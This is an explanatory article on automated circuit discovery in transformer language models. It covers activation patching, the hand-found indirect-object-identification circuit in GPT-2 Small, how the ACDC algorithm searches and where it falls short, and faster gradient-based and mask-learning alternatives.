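# Automated circuit discovery in transformer models, and whether it can replace expert checks of explanations

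## Circuits, patching experiments and the expert's workflow

Automated circuit discovery uses a computer program to find which small part of a neural network produces a given behavior. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. The networks are usually transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Researchers represent such a model as a computational graph, with the model's parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that they believe produces one behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

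Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments on a model's internal values. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presented ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a program that does part of that work, and faster programs followed. Someone analyzing a circuit by hand tries to find the parts that matter, which is called localization, and to explain what each of them does. The explanation can be wrong even when the parts are correctly identified. ACDC and its successors find the parts, which leaves open how far they can relieve experts of checking the explanation.

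### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, that reflects how likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the tokens, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

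A layer has two kinds of parts, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with the "keys" at that position and every earlier one, giving more weight to positions whose keys match better. The head then adds a weighted mix of "values" from those positions to the stream at the current one. Researchers say that a head attends to a word when it puts much of its weight there. The MLP block is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions.

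Because every part only adds, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoded input, and $\text{Attn}_k$ is itself the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer $k$.

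This sum is the reason the graph has edges between layers that are not neighbors. The output of a head in layer 2 is still a separate term in the sum when a head in layer 9 takes its input, so the first head feeds the second directly despite the six layers between them. Elhage and colleagues describe such a link by "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that most of this research uses, has only 12 layers of 12 heads each, yet Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in their graph of it. A finer graph, with a node for each neuron or for each token position, has many more.

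### Patching and ablation

Researchers learn what a part contributes by changing its value and measuring what happens to the output. They start with a clean prompt that elicits the behavior and a corrupted prompt that is the same except for a change that removes the behavior or alters the right answer. In the best-studied case, indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" should be completed with "John". Changing the second "Mary" to "John" makes "Mary" the right completion.

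The usual metric is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Suppose "John" has a logit of 15 and "Mary" has 12. The difference is 3, which makes "John" about 20 times as probable as "Mary" ($e^3 \approx 20$). On the corrupted prompt, the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary" might be −3.

Activation patching runs the model on one prompt but replaces one internal value (an activation) with its value from a run on the other prompt. If putting a head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −3 to 0, the patch has closed half of the gap between the corrupted run's −3 and the clean run's 3. This patch scores 0.5 on the normalized scale in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), where 1 means full recovery.

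The result of a patching experiment can depend on the direction of the patch. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run, from noising, which puts corrupted values into a clean one. In their example, a part C depends on parts A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone does not restore the behavior, while corrupting A alone breaks it. If either one is enough, corrupting A alone changes nothing because B is still enough, so a researcher who only corrupts one part at a time will overlook both.

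The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching can only reveal parts of the model whose values differ between the two prompts. A head that raises the logits of all names does the same thing on both IOI prompts above, so patching it has no effect. Researchers can use this limit to distinguish heads that carry different information. Suppose they swap the names everywhere, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer changes from "John" to "Mary", but it is still the name that came first. Patching therefore still detects a head that carries the name itself, but no longer detects one that carries only the answer's position.

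Ablation means removing a part's contribution altogether, and there are three common ways to do it. For example, a head's output along some direction might be 6 on the clean prompt, 4 on average over many prompts and 1 on the corrupted prompt.

- Zero ablation changes the 6 to 0. Later parts may rely on the head's usual output as a constant, so a zero can upset them for reasons that have nothing to do with the task.
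- Mean ablation changes the 6 to 4. This erases whatever varies across the prompts in the average and keeps whatever they share.
- Ablation with a value from another prompt, also known as resample ablation or an interchange intervention, changes the 6 to 1. The model at least receives a value that it really produces on some input. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method because more interpretability projects have used it.

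The logit difference is convenient because it compares only two tokens, but it misses changes to the others. In a corrupted run, the model strongly favors the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like a partial repair. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln (P_i/Q_i)$, where $P$ comes from the intact model and $Q$ from the altered one. If the intact model gives "John" 80% and "Mary" 20%, and the altered model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.19; for identical outputs it is 0. The divergence counts every departure from the original model's output, in either direction, including departures irrelevant to the task.

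### A circuit found by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 Small performs the IOI task. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

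A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 heads do something close to this, and sorted them into seven classes. The table describes their roles on the "John and Mary" sentence above, where Mary is the subject (the "S" in "S-inhibition").

| Class | Heads | Role |
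|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repeated "Mary" by another route, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "Mary" |
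| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "John" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Ordinary patching lets a changed head affect everything downstream, so they devised path patching, which limits the change to the route from a sending head to a chosen receiver. They replaced the sender's output with its value on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, and froze every other head at its original value. They then recorded the receiver's resulting input and ran the model again with only that input changed.

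With the logits as the receiver, three heads sharply lowered the logit difference when patched. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this independently of the heads' attention patterns on the IOI sentences, they computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the same patching experiment, two other heads, the negative name movers, had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues speculated that these help the model avoid confident mistakes.

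Wang and colleagues next asked what steers the name movers' attention. They made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads, which attend mostly to the second "Mary" and could be passing on either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To test this, they built altered sentences that scrambled or reversed one signal and left the other intact, then patched in the four heads' outputs from those sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the name was scrambled and the position left intact. It fell to −0.99 when the position was reversed and the name left intact, so the model now preferred the wrong answer. Both signals therefore matter, but position matters more. Tracing back one more step led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, where the position signal originates.

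The work also had its surprises and its loose ends. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. They kept eight of these as backup name movers, with a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. They did not analyze the MLP blocks, although disabling all of those after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, and they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. (They did run the circuit on its own, with the rest of the model ablated.)

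Zhang and Nanda later tried to recover the circuit with a simpler procedure, plain activation patching of one head at a time. When they measured effects by logit difference, they found only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires both path patching and extensive inspection by hand.

### The workflow, and the step that ACDC automates

Conmy and colleagues looked at several such studies and saw the same routine in each. One of their examples is the Greater-Than study, in which Hanna, Liu and Variengien gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and investigated how the model arrives at a later year.

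1. **Choose a behavior, a dataset and a metric.** The behavior is completing the year with a number above 17. The dataset is a collection of such sentences, with a corrupted set whose starting years end in "01" and so favor no particular completion. The metric is the probability of the numbers above 17 minus that of the rest.
2. **Choose the level of detail.** The nodes of the graph can be whole heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position.
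3. **Patch until only the needed edges remain.** Starting at the output, researchers test which incoming connections matter, discard the others and move on to the parts that feed the survivors. *This is the step that ACDC automates*, by testing edge after edge and deleting those whose corruption barely changes the output.
4. **Explain the parts.** In the Greater-Than study, early parts respond to the "17" and later ones raise the logits of larger numbers.

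Conmy and colleagues number only the first three as steps and treat explanation as something that comes after the subgraph is found. They describe automating explanation as an exciting direction for further research. The user also has to choose the dataset, metric and graph. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) are unimpressed by ACDC's accuracy in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Atkinson attributes its fame instead to the framing of circuit discovery as something a program can do, with results that researchers can grade against known circuits.

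That framing covers only localization. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares the manual and automated workflows. In the manual workflow, researchers locate the components, interpret each one's role, and then evaluate the result. In the automated workflow, a program scores the edges, selects a subgraph and measures its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior with everything else ablated. This workflow doesn't require anyone to explain what any component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that programs increasingly handle localization, while explanation remains largely manual and hard to scale.

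The S-inhibition heads show why the gap matters. Suppose a search returns exactly the right edges, including those from these four heads to the name movers' queries. One researcher believes the heads transmit the name "Mary", and another believes they transmit a position. Both accounts fit the same subgraph and get the same faithfulness score, because the score is calculated without using either account. Wang and colleagues separated the two with an explanation check, an experiment whose result could have shown one of them to be wrong. They had to think of both possibilities before they could build sentences that distinguished them.

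The two jobs overlap somewhat. Patching with well-chosen prompts does give evidence about function, as the exchange of names above illustrates, and a program can repeat a search on many pairs of prompts far faster than a person can. A good subgraph also reduces the number of parts to explain, from 144 heads to a few dozen in the IOI case. Even so, Barez and colleagues hold that a circuit made of heads and MLP blocks should come with a test and an explanation of each node's role. A program can now find the subgraph, but it is much less clear that finding it, however reliably, checks anyone's explanation of what it computes.

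## How ACDC searches for a circuit

ACDC starts with the whole model, represented as a computational graph $G$, and deletes edges one at a time, making a deletion permanent if it changes the output by less than a threshold $\tau$. The user supplies $G$, $\tau$, a set of clean prompts $x_i$, and a corrupted version $x_i'$ of each prompt. The remaining edges form the circuit $H$.

### The algorithm line by line

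Before the search, ACDC runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. Deleting the edge from node $w$ to node $v$ then means that $v$ receives $w$'s stored output in place of its current one, while the other nodes that read from $w$ still get the current one. Since every node reads a sum, its input becomes

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{w \to v \,\in\, H} a_w \; + \sum_{w \to v \,\notin\, H} a'_w$$

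where $a_w$ is $w$'s output in the current run and $a'_w$ its stored output. To score a subgraph, ACDC runs the model this way on the clean prompts and compares its predictions with the full model's. The score, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\|H)$, is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts. The full graph scores 0.

```
H ← G, with nodes sorted from output to input
for each node v in H:
    for each node w that feeds v:
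        H_new ← H without the edge w → v
        if D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ:
            H ← H_new
return H
```

ACDC sorts the nodes so that each one comes before the nodes that feed it. The outer loop therefore starts at the logits and works back to the input. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand in the same direction. This order also makes much of the pruning trivial. If a node has already lost all its outgoing edges when the loop reaches it, it can't affect the output. Deleting its incoming edges then adds exactly 0 to the divergence, so ACDC removes them all.

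The inner loop visits the nodes that feed into $v$ in an order the user can set. Conmy and colleagues normally went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On one task they got better results by visiting the heads in ascending order.

The "if" line compares the trial subgraph with the current one, so it measures a deletion's effect given everything ACDC has already deleted. This can differ considerably from the deletion's effect in the intact model. The comparison is signed, so if a deletion brings the output closer to the full model's, the increase is negative and ACDC removes the edge. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses this signed rule, with the original code's option to threshold the absolute value switched off. Conmy and colleagues had tried a rule that deletes an edge only if the metric changes little in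 either direction, and found it much less effective on IOI.

ACDC never restores a deleted edge or retests a kept one. A kept edge can therefore remain in the circuit after it becomes useless, which happens if the search later deletes every edge into its source node. For their main IOI result, Conmy and colleagues removed every edge that was not on a path from the input. This does not change the computation, because those edges already carried corrupted values.

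### What the user's choices control

ACDC's result can only be as detailed as the graph it searches. One test case was a small model that completes Python docstrings by predicting which function argument comes next. Researchers studying the model by hand had found that one head did two different jobs at two token positions. Conmy and colleagues did not give each position its own node, because that would have made the search much slower, so their output could not separate the two jobs.

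ACDC can detect a component only if the corrupted prompts change its activations. Conmy and colleagues also searched tiny transformers built with tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. Some components of these models depend only on a token's position, so a corrupted prompt of the same length leaves their activations unchanged. ACDC missed those components until the researchers scrambled the positional information in the corrupted runs as well.

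ACDC can use a metric other than KL divergence, but this changes what the search optimizes. In one run of an early version that maximized the logit difference on IOI, the subgraph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0. Some searches on this metric ended with subgraphs that scored above 15, when the full model scored about 4. Such subgraphs describe the model poorly because they perform the task more strongly than it does. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was "the least flawed" metric they had tried, though logit difference worked better on the docstring task.

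A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. The docstring model has 1,377 edges. With $\tau = 0.005$, ACDC kept 258 of them and the circuit's divergence from the model was 0.33; with $\tau = 0.095$, it kept 34 and the divergence was 1.2. ACDC does not choose the threshold, so the step it automates still depends on a human decision. In their study of Pythia, a family of open language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds per model. They discarded any threshold that another beat on both size and divergence, filtered the rest by minimum quality standards, and then had a person choose. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8.

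### What a search costs

Each trial takes one evaluation of the model on the prompts, since the current subgraph's divergence is already known from the last accepted trial. With queries, keys and values as separate nodes, GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges, so a full search needs about that many evaluations. In the IOI experiment, which uses 50 prompts, this means running the model on a prompt about 1.6 million times. Testing every possible subgraph would take $2^{32{,}923}$ evaluations, a number with almost 10,000 digits. ACDC needs only one trial per edge because it is greedy, meaning that it makes a final decision on each edge when it tests it, without looking ahead.

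The main IOI run, which treated each head as a single node, took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 (a data-center chip). On the finer graph, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. A larger model takes longer because it usually has more edges and each evaluation is slower. Bayat Makou and colleagues report run times of 80 seconds for the smallest Pythia model, with 1,324 edges, and 3.5 hours for one with 10,009. Their project used about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, including 289 hours to choose thresholds.

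*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) introduced AutoCircuit, a library that runs ACDC considerably faster than the original code, at least on the tiny two-layer model used for the comparison. But the number of trials still grows with the size of the graph, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) says ACDC would take impractically long on a graph split by token position. These long running times led researchers to gradient methods, which estimate the effects of all edges together.

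### Two heads that back each other up

Greedy search has trouble with redundancy. Suppose heads A and B do the same job and either one is enough. Deleting the edge from A to the output raises the divergence by 0.01, and so does deleting the edge from B, but deleting both raises it by 0.90. With $\tau = 0.05$, the search goes as follows.

| Order | First trial | Second trial | Circuit contains |
|---|---|---|---|
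| A, then B | Delete A: 0 → 0.01, an increase of 0.01. Accepted. | Delete B: 0.01 → 0.90, an increase of 0.89. Rejected. | B |
| B, then A | Delete B: 0 → 0.01, an increase of 0.01. Accepted. | Delete A: 0.01 → 0.90, an increase of 0.89. Rejected. | A |

When two heads, A and B, do the same job, ACDC always removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. The circuits from the two testing orders both reproduce the model almost perfectly, but neither shows that the model has a second head for the job. If ACDC tests A first, the circuit includes B but not A, and a reader would be wrong to conclude that A does not do the job.

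A threshold of 0.01 or less would keep both heads here, but also many unimportant edges elsewhere. Even a threshold that low fails when one head can fully replace the other. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer containing an OR gate, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The gate outputs 1 if either head outputs 1. Deleting one input doesn't change the output while the other is still 1, so ACDC deletes it at any positive threshold. In their test, it recovered only one of the two inputs.

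Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give a formula for when this kind of dependence arises. Let two edges feed the same component, and let deleting them change its input by the vectors $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The interaction $I$ is the effect of deleting both minus the two separate effects, which in the example is $0.90 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.88$. For small changes,

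$$I \approx \Delta_1^{\top} Q \, \Delta_2$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's input. If the metric responds linearly to that input, $Q$ is zero and the effects simply add up. Otherwise, the importance of one edge can depend on whether the other is still there, and no list of separate edge scores captures that.

The order of testing changes which circuit ACDC finds in real models, which have plenty of redundancy, as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit showed. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled the order of the heads within each layer of GPT-2 Small and reran the IOI search with the same threshold. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least one.

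One remedy is to try several pruning orders. *LAWFUL* (2026) does this in a different greedy search, which prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result, though this may not be the smallest circuit possible. This would not help much with the two heads above, because every order gives a circuit with one head and the search would still report only one of those circuits. Comparing the circuits from different orders is more informative because it would show both A and B.

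### What the stopping rule guarantees

The rule does put a ceiling on the final divergence. Let $D_0 = 0$ be the divergence of the full graph and $D_j$ the divergence after the $j$-th accepted deletion. Rejected trials leave the subgraph as it was, so they drop out. Each accepted deletion satisfies $D_j - D_{j-1} < \tau$. After $k$ deletions, the intermediate terms cancel and

$$D_k = (D_1 - D_0) + (D_2 - D_1) + \dots + (D_k - D_{k-1}) < k\tau$$

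In the two-head example $k = 1$, so the ceiling is 0.05, and the actual divergence is 0.01. The ceiling is a useful guarantee here but not with thousands of deletions, as three published runs illustrate. The first two rows use figures from Conmy and colleagues, and the last uses figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who measured the divergence on prompts held out from the search.

| Model | $\tau$ | Edges deleted | Ceiling $k\tau$ | Measured divergence |
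|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring model | 0.095 | 1,343 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Docstring model | 0.005 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.000251 | 77,137 | 19 | 0.285 |

A ceiling of 128 rules out almost nothing, because even a circuit that gave every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the model by at most $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. The measured values are far below 128 because most deletions increase the divergence by much less than $\tau$. In the first row, the average increase per deletion was below 0.001, about a hundredth of $\tau$.

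Users could make the ceiling meaningful by choosing a much smaller $\tau$, but guaranteeing a divergence below 1 on GPT-2 Small would require a value of about 0.00003. Conmy and colleagues already describe 0.004 as very small, and at that setting ACDC kept 443 of the model's edges. So in practice, researchers measure the finished circuit's divergence instead of relying on the ceiling.

Even a tight bound would cover only the average over the prompts used in the search. An average of 0.1 over 50 prompts is compatible with 49 perfect matches and one prompt where the divergence is 5. On other prompts, the deleted edges may matter and the sum above does not apply. Nor does a modest divergence ensure that the circuit performs the task. The 34-edge docstring circuit, with its divergence of 1.2, had a mean logit difference of −1.7 against the full model's 0.48, so on average it favored a wrong argument.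 (The circuit that experts had proposed for this model did about as badly, at −1.6.)

Like the faithfulness score, the bound comes only from comparing outputs, so it is also silent on what any part computes.

### From a subgraph to an account of what it does

Early in their paper, Conmy and colleagues present ACDC as a tool that fully automates the patching step of the workflow. In their conclusion, however, they acknowledge that ACDC tends to miss some kinds of components, such as the negative name movers, and that its results are very sensitive to the metric and other settings. They write that these limitations "prevent" full automation of even that step. They leave the systematic variation of corrupted prompts to future work.

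The ACDC paper describes its aim as finding an outline of an algorithm "rather than verifying" one. An appendix explains the difference by comparing ACDC with causal scrubbing, a method for testing a stated hypothesis about a model's internals. In causal scrubbing, the researcher can specify *what information* a node represents, and the test swaps in activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. ACDC runs through thousands of much simpler hypotheses, each stating only that a particular edge does not matter. Because of this restriction, each test takes little compute, but the output contains no testable claim about what the circuit's parts do.

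In a project on gendered pronouns, Mathwin and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They chose 100 such prompts and corrupted versions such as "That person is a really great friend, isn't". They also chose a graph that had separate nodes for the name and four other tokens and grouped the remaining positions together. With $\tau = 0.05$, ACDC returned a subgraph in which MLP blocks played a larger part than they had in the IOI circuit.

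The researchers interpreted the circuit as a three-step route. First, a head and the MLP block in layer 0 process the name. Two heads in layers 4 and 6 then move information from the name to the position of the word "is". At that position, the MLP block in layer 7 had more incoming edges than any other node. Finally, heads in layers 9 and 10 read from "is" and produce the pronoun. This route was surprising because "is" has no gender and the late heads could have attended to the name directly. Conmy and colleagues describe it as early evidence of a pattern that later work called summarization, in which a model collects information at an intermediate token.

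ACDC found the edges, but people worked out an account of what information moves along them and then tested it. Mathwin and colleagues looked at the heads' attention in ordinary runs of the model, with nothing ablated. As the account predicted, the heads in layers 4 and 6 attended to the name, and the late heads attended to "is". Path patching gave further evidence that the route through "is" matters.

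This is decent support for the route, but weaker support for the claim that the route carries gender. The corrupted prompts replace "Dave" with "person", which removes both the name and its gender, so the search would also keep an edge that carries the name itself. Replacing "Dave" with another man's name would help to tell the two apart, because it should affect a part that carries the name but hardly change one that carries only gender.

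## Faster and newer search methods

Later methods use less compute than ACDC, evaluate edges together instead of in sequence, or do both. The fastest estimate every edge's effect from gradients. Others train an adjustable switch for each edge. Of two methods from 2026, one accounts for parts of the model that compensate for each other, and the other applies what it learned on some behaviors to new ones.

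### Estimating effects from gradients

The gradient of a metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations estimates how much patching would change the metric, without a patched run.

Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed a version of this idea in 2019, before ACDC. Their head importance score for pruning (HISP) scales each head's output by a factor $\xi$ and measures how sensitive the loss is to $\xi$, then ranks the heads and keeps the top $k$. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes HISP as a predecessor of ACDC. To compare the two methods, Conmy and colleagues let $\xi$ run from a head's corrupted output at 0 to its clean output at 1. By the chain rule, the sensitivity is then the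 difference between the two outputs times the gradient. HISP scores whole components, so to get a subgraph, researchers have to include every edge between the components it keeps.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored individual edges instead, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

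$$(a'_u - a_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the metric $L$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. One forward pass on each prompt supplies all the activations, and one backward pass on the clean prompt supplies all the gradients. After that, an edge costs only the product of two vectors. EAP sorts the edges by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top $k$. On GPT-2 Small, three passes take the place of up to 33,000 evaluations.

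Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits that experts had published for three tasks, and EAP matched the expert circuits better than ACDC did on two of them. This is surprising because EAP's scores are poor estimates of the effects of patching. On the small docstring model, they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to overestimate an effect by a factor of about two. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which beat EAP alone on the docstring task.

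EAP also can't use KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues preferred. On the clean prompt with nothing patched, the KL divergence from the original model is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is zero and every edge would score zero. EAP therefore needs a metric designed for the task, such as the logit difference.

### Flat regions

The same failure can affect single edges under any metric. Suppose the metric as a function of an activation $a$ is $L(a) = \min(a, 1)$, and that $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The function is flat above 1, so the gradient at the clean value is zero, even though patching changes the metric from 1 to 0.

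| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True change | $\min(0,1) - \min(3,1)$ | −1 |
| EAP, with the gradient at 3 | $(0 - 3) \times 0$ | 0 |
| Average of the gradients at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | $(0 - 3) \times \frac{1 + 0 + 0}{3}$ | −1 |

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, turned this averaging into EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a model's output to its input tokens. They blend the embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens) of the clean prompt, $z$, and the corrupted prompt, $z'$, in $m$ steps and run the model on each blend. The score becomes

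$$(a'_u - a_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

They use $m = 5$, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. Five points spaced this way on the toy function (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) would give −0.6, which is still wrong but not zero. The blends also make the KL divergence usable, since its gradient is zero at the clean prompt but not away from it.

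For a function of one variable, averaging the gradient over the whole path gives the exact change. This is not guaranteed for an edge in a network, because a blended prompt changes every activation at once, while patching an edge changes only one. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. However, EAP-IG's scores correlated better with true patching effects, and it was better at identifying the few most important edges.

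On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and the same was true on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the largest model tested. The gap was widest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely at every size below 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. On IOI, though, both methods leveled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on true patching scores passed 80%.

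A cruder method, averaging the gradients at just the clean and corrupted prompts, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking a gradient somewhere other than the clean prompt, and less from approximating the integral well. EAP-IG has since become a common default, although *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) found that its circuits change considerably when the prompts are resampled.

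### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) handles bad gradients differently. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back through its layers. RelP computes this coefficient by running the backward pass with some quantities held constant. For example, layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation, and RelP treats that standard deviation as a fixed number. It also treats an activation function as the input times a factor, and holds the factor fixed.

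The toy function shows why this can help. At $a = 3$, $\min(a, 1)$ equals $a \times \frac{1}{3}$. Holding the $\frac{1}{3}$ fixed gives a slope of $\frac{1}{3}$ and an estimated change of $-3 \times \frac{1}{3} = -1$, which is correct. But the rule is exact here only because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 2, the true change would be 0. The EAP estimate would also be 0, while the fixed-factor estimate would be $-\frac{1}{3}$.

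RelP needs the same three passes as EAP, but the user has to choose suitable rules for each architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 IOI prompts by correlating its scores for whole components, rather than edges, with the effects of real activation patching. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with ordinary gradients to 0.956 with RelP. The gains for attention were mostly smaller, and in GPT-2 Small ordinary gradients did slightly better (0.979 against 0.962). On the largest model, Qwen2-7B, RelP's correlations were 0.55 to 0.62, which is better than the 0.23 to 0.47 of ordinary gradients but weak for a method meant to scale. They also used RelP to find circuits of learned features in a small Pythia model, and these were about as faithful as the circuits found by integrated gradients with ten steps.

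The circuit depends heavily on the choice of estimator. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23.

### Learning which edges to keep

These methods, like exact patching, score each part with the rest of the model intact, which causes a problem that better gradients cannot fix. Heads A and B in the earlier example back each other up, so even exact scores would put both near the bottom of the ranking. A circuit built from the top of that ranking would leave out both heads, whereas ACDC keeps one of them.

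Mask-learning methods avoid this by evaluating many deletions together. Each part gets a mask, a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once while the model's weights stay frozen. Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021. It applies masks to nodes, and its training objective rewards task performance and penalizes masks that are likely to be nonzero. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method for GPT-2 Small and some smaller models, and found that it recovered known circuits less well than ACDC.

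Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges. The input to node $v$ becomes

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u} \left( z_{uv}\, a_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, a'_u \right)$$

If every mask $z_{uv}$ is 0 or 1, this is the same sum that ACDC uses. Values in between mix the clean and corrupted outputs, which makes the divergence a smooth function of the masks. Edge Pruning minimizes the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the share of deleted edges toward a target. After training, it rounds the masks to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to add a mask for each node, because they had trouble reaching small circuits with edge masks alone.

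This takes extra memory because each node reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, instead of the running sum that all nodes share in an ordinary transformer, so the program has to store all those outputs separately. The running time depends mainly on the number of training steps. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, using one Nvidia H100 chip, with each method removing about 96.6% of GPT-2 Small's edges.

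| Method | Time, 200 prompts | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | Divergence, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Giving EAP more prompts did not help, so a shortage of data does not explain its error on this task. At equal faithfulness, ACDC's circuit had 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning's. The methods' results were much closer on simpler tasks, with a single template or only two possible answers.

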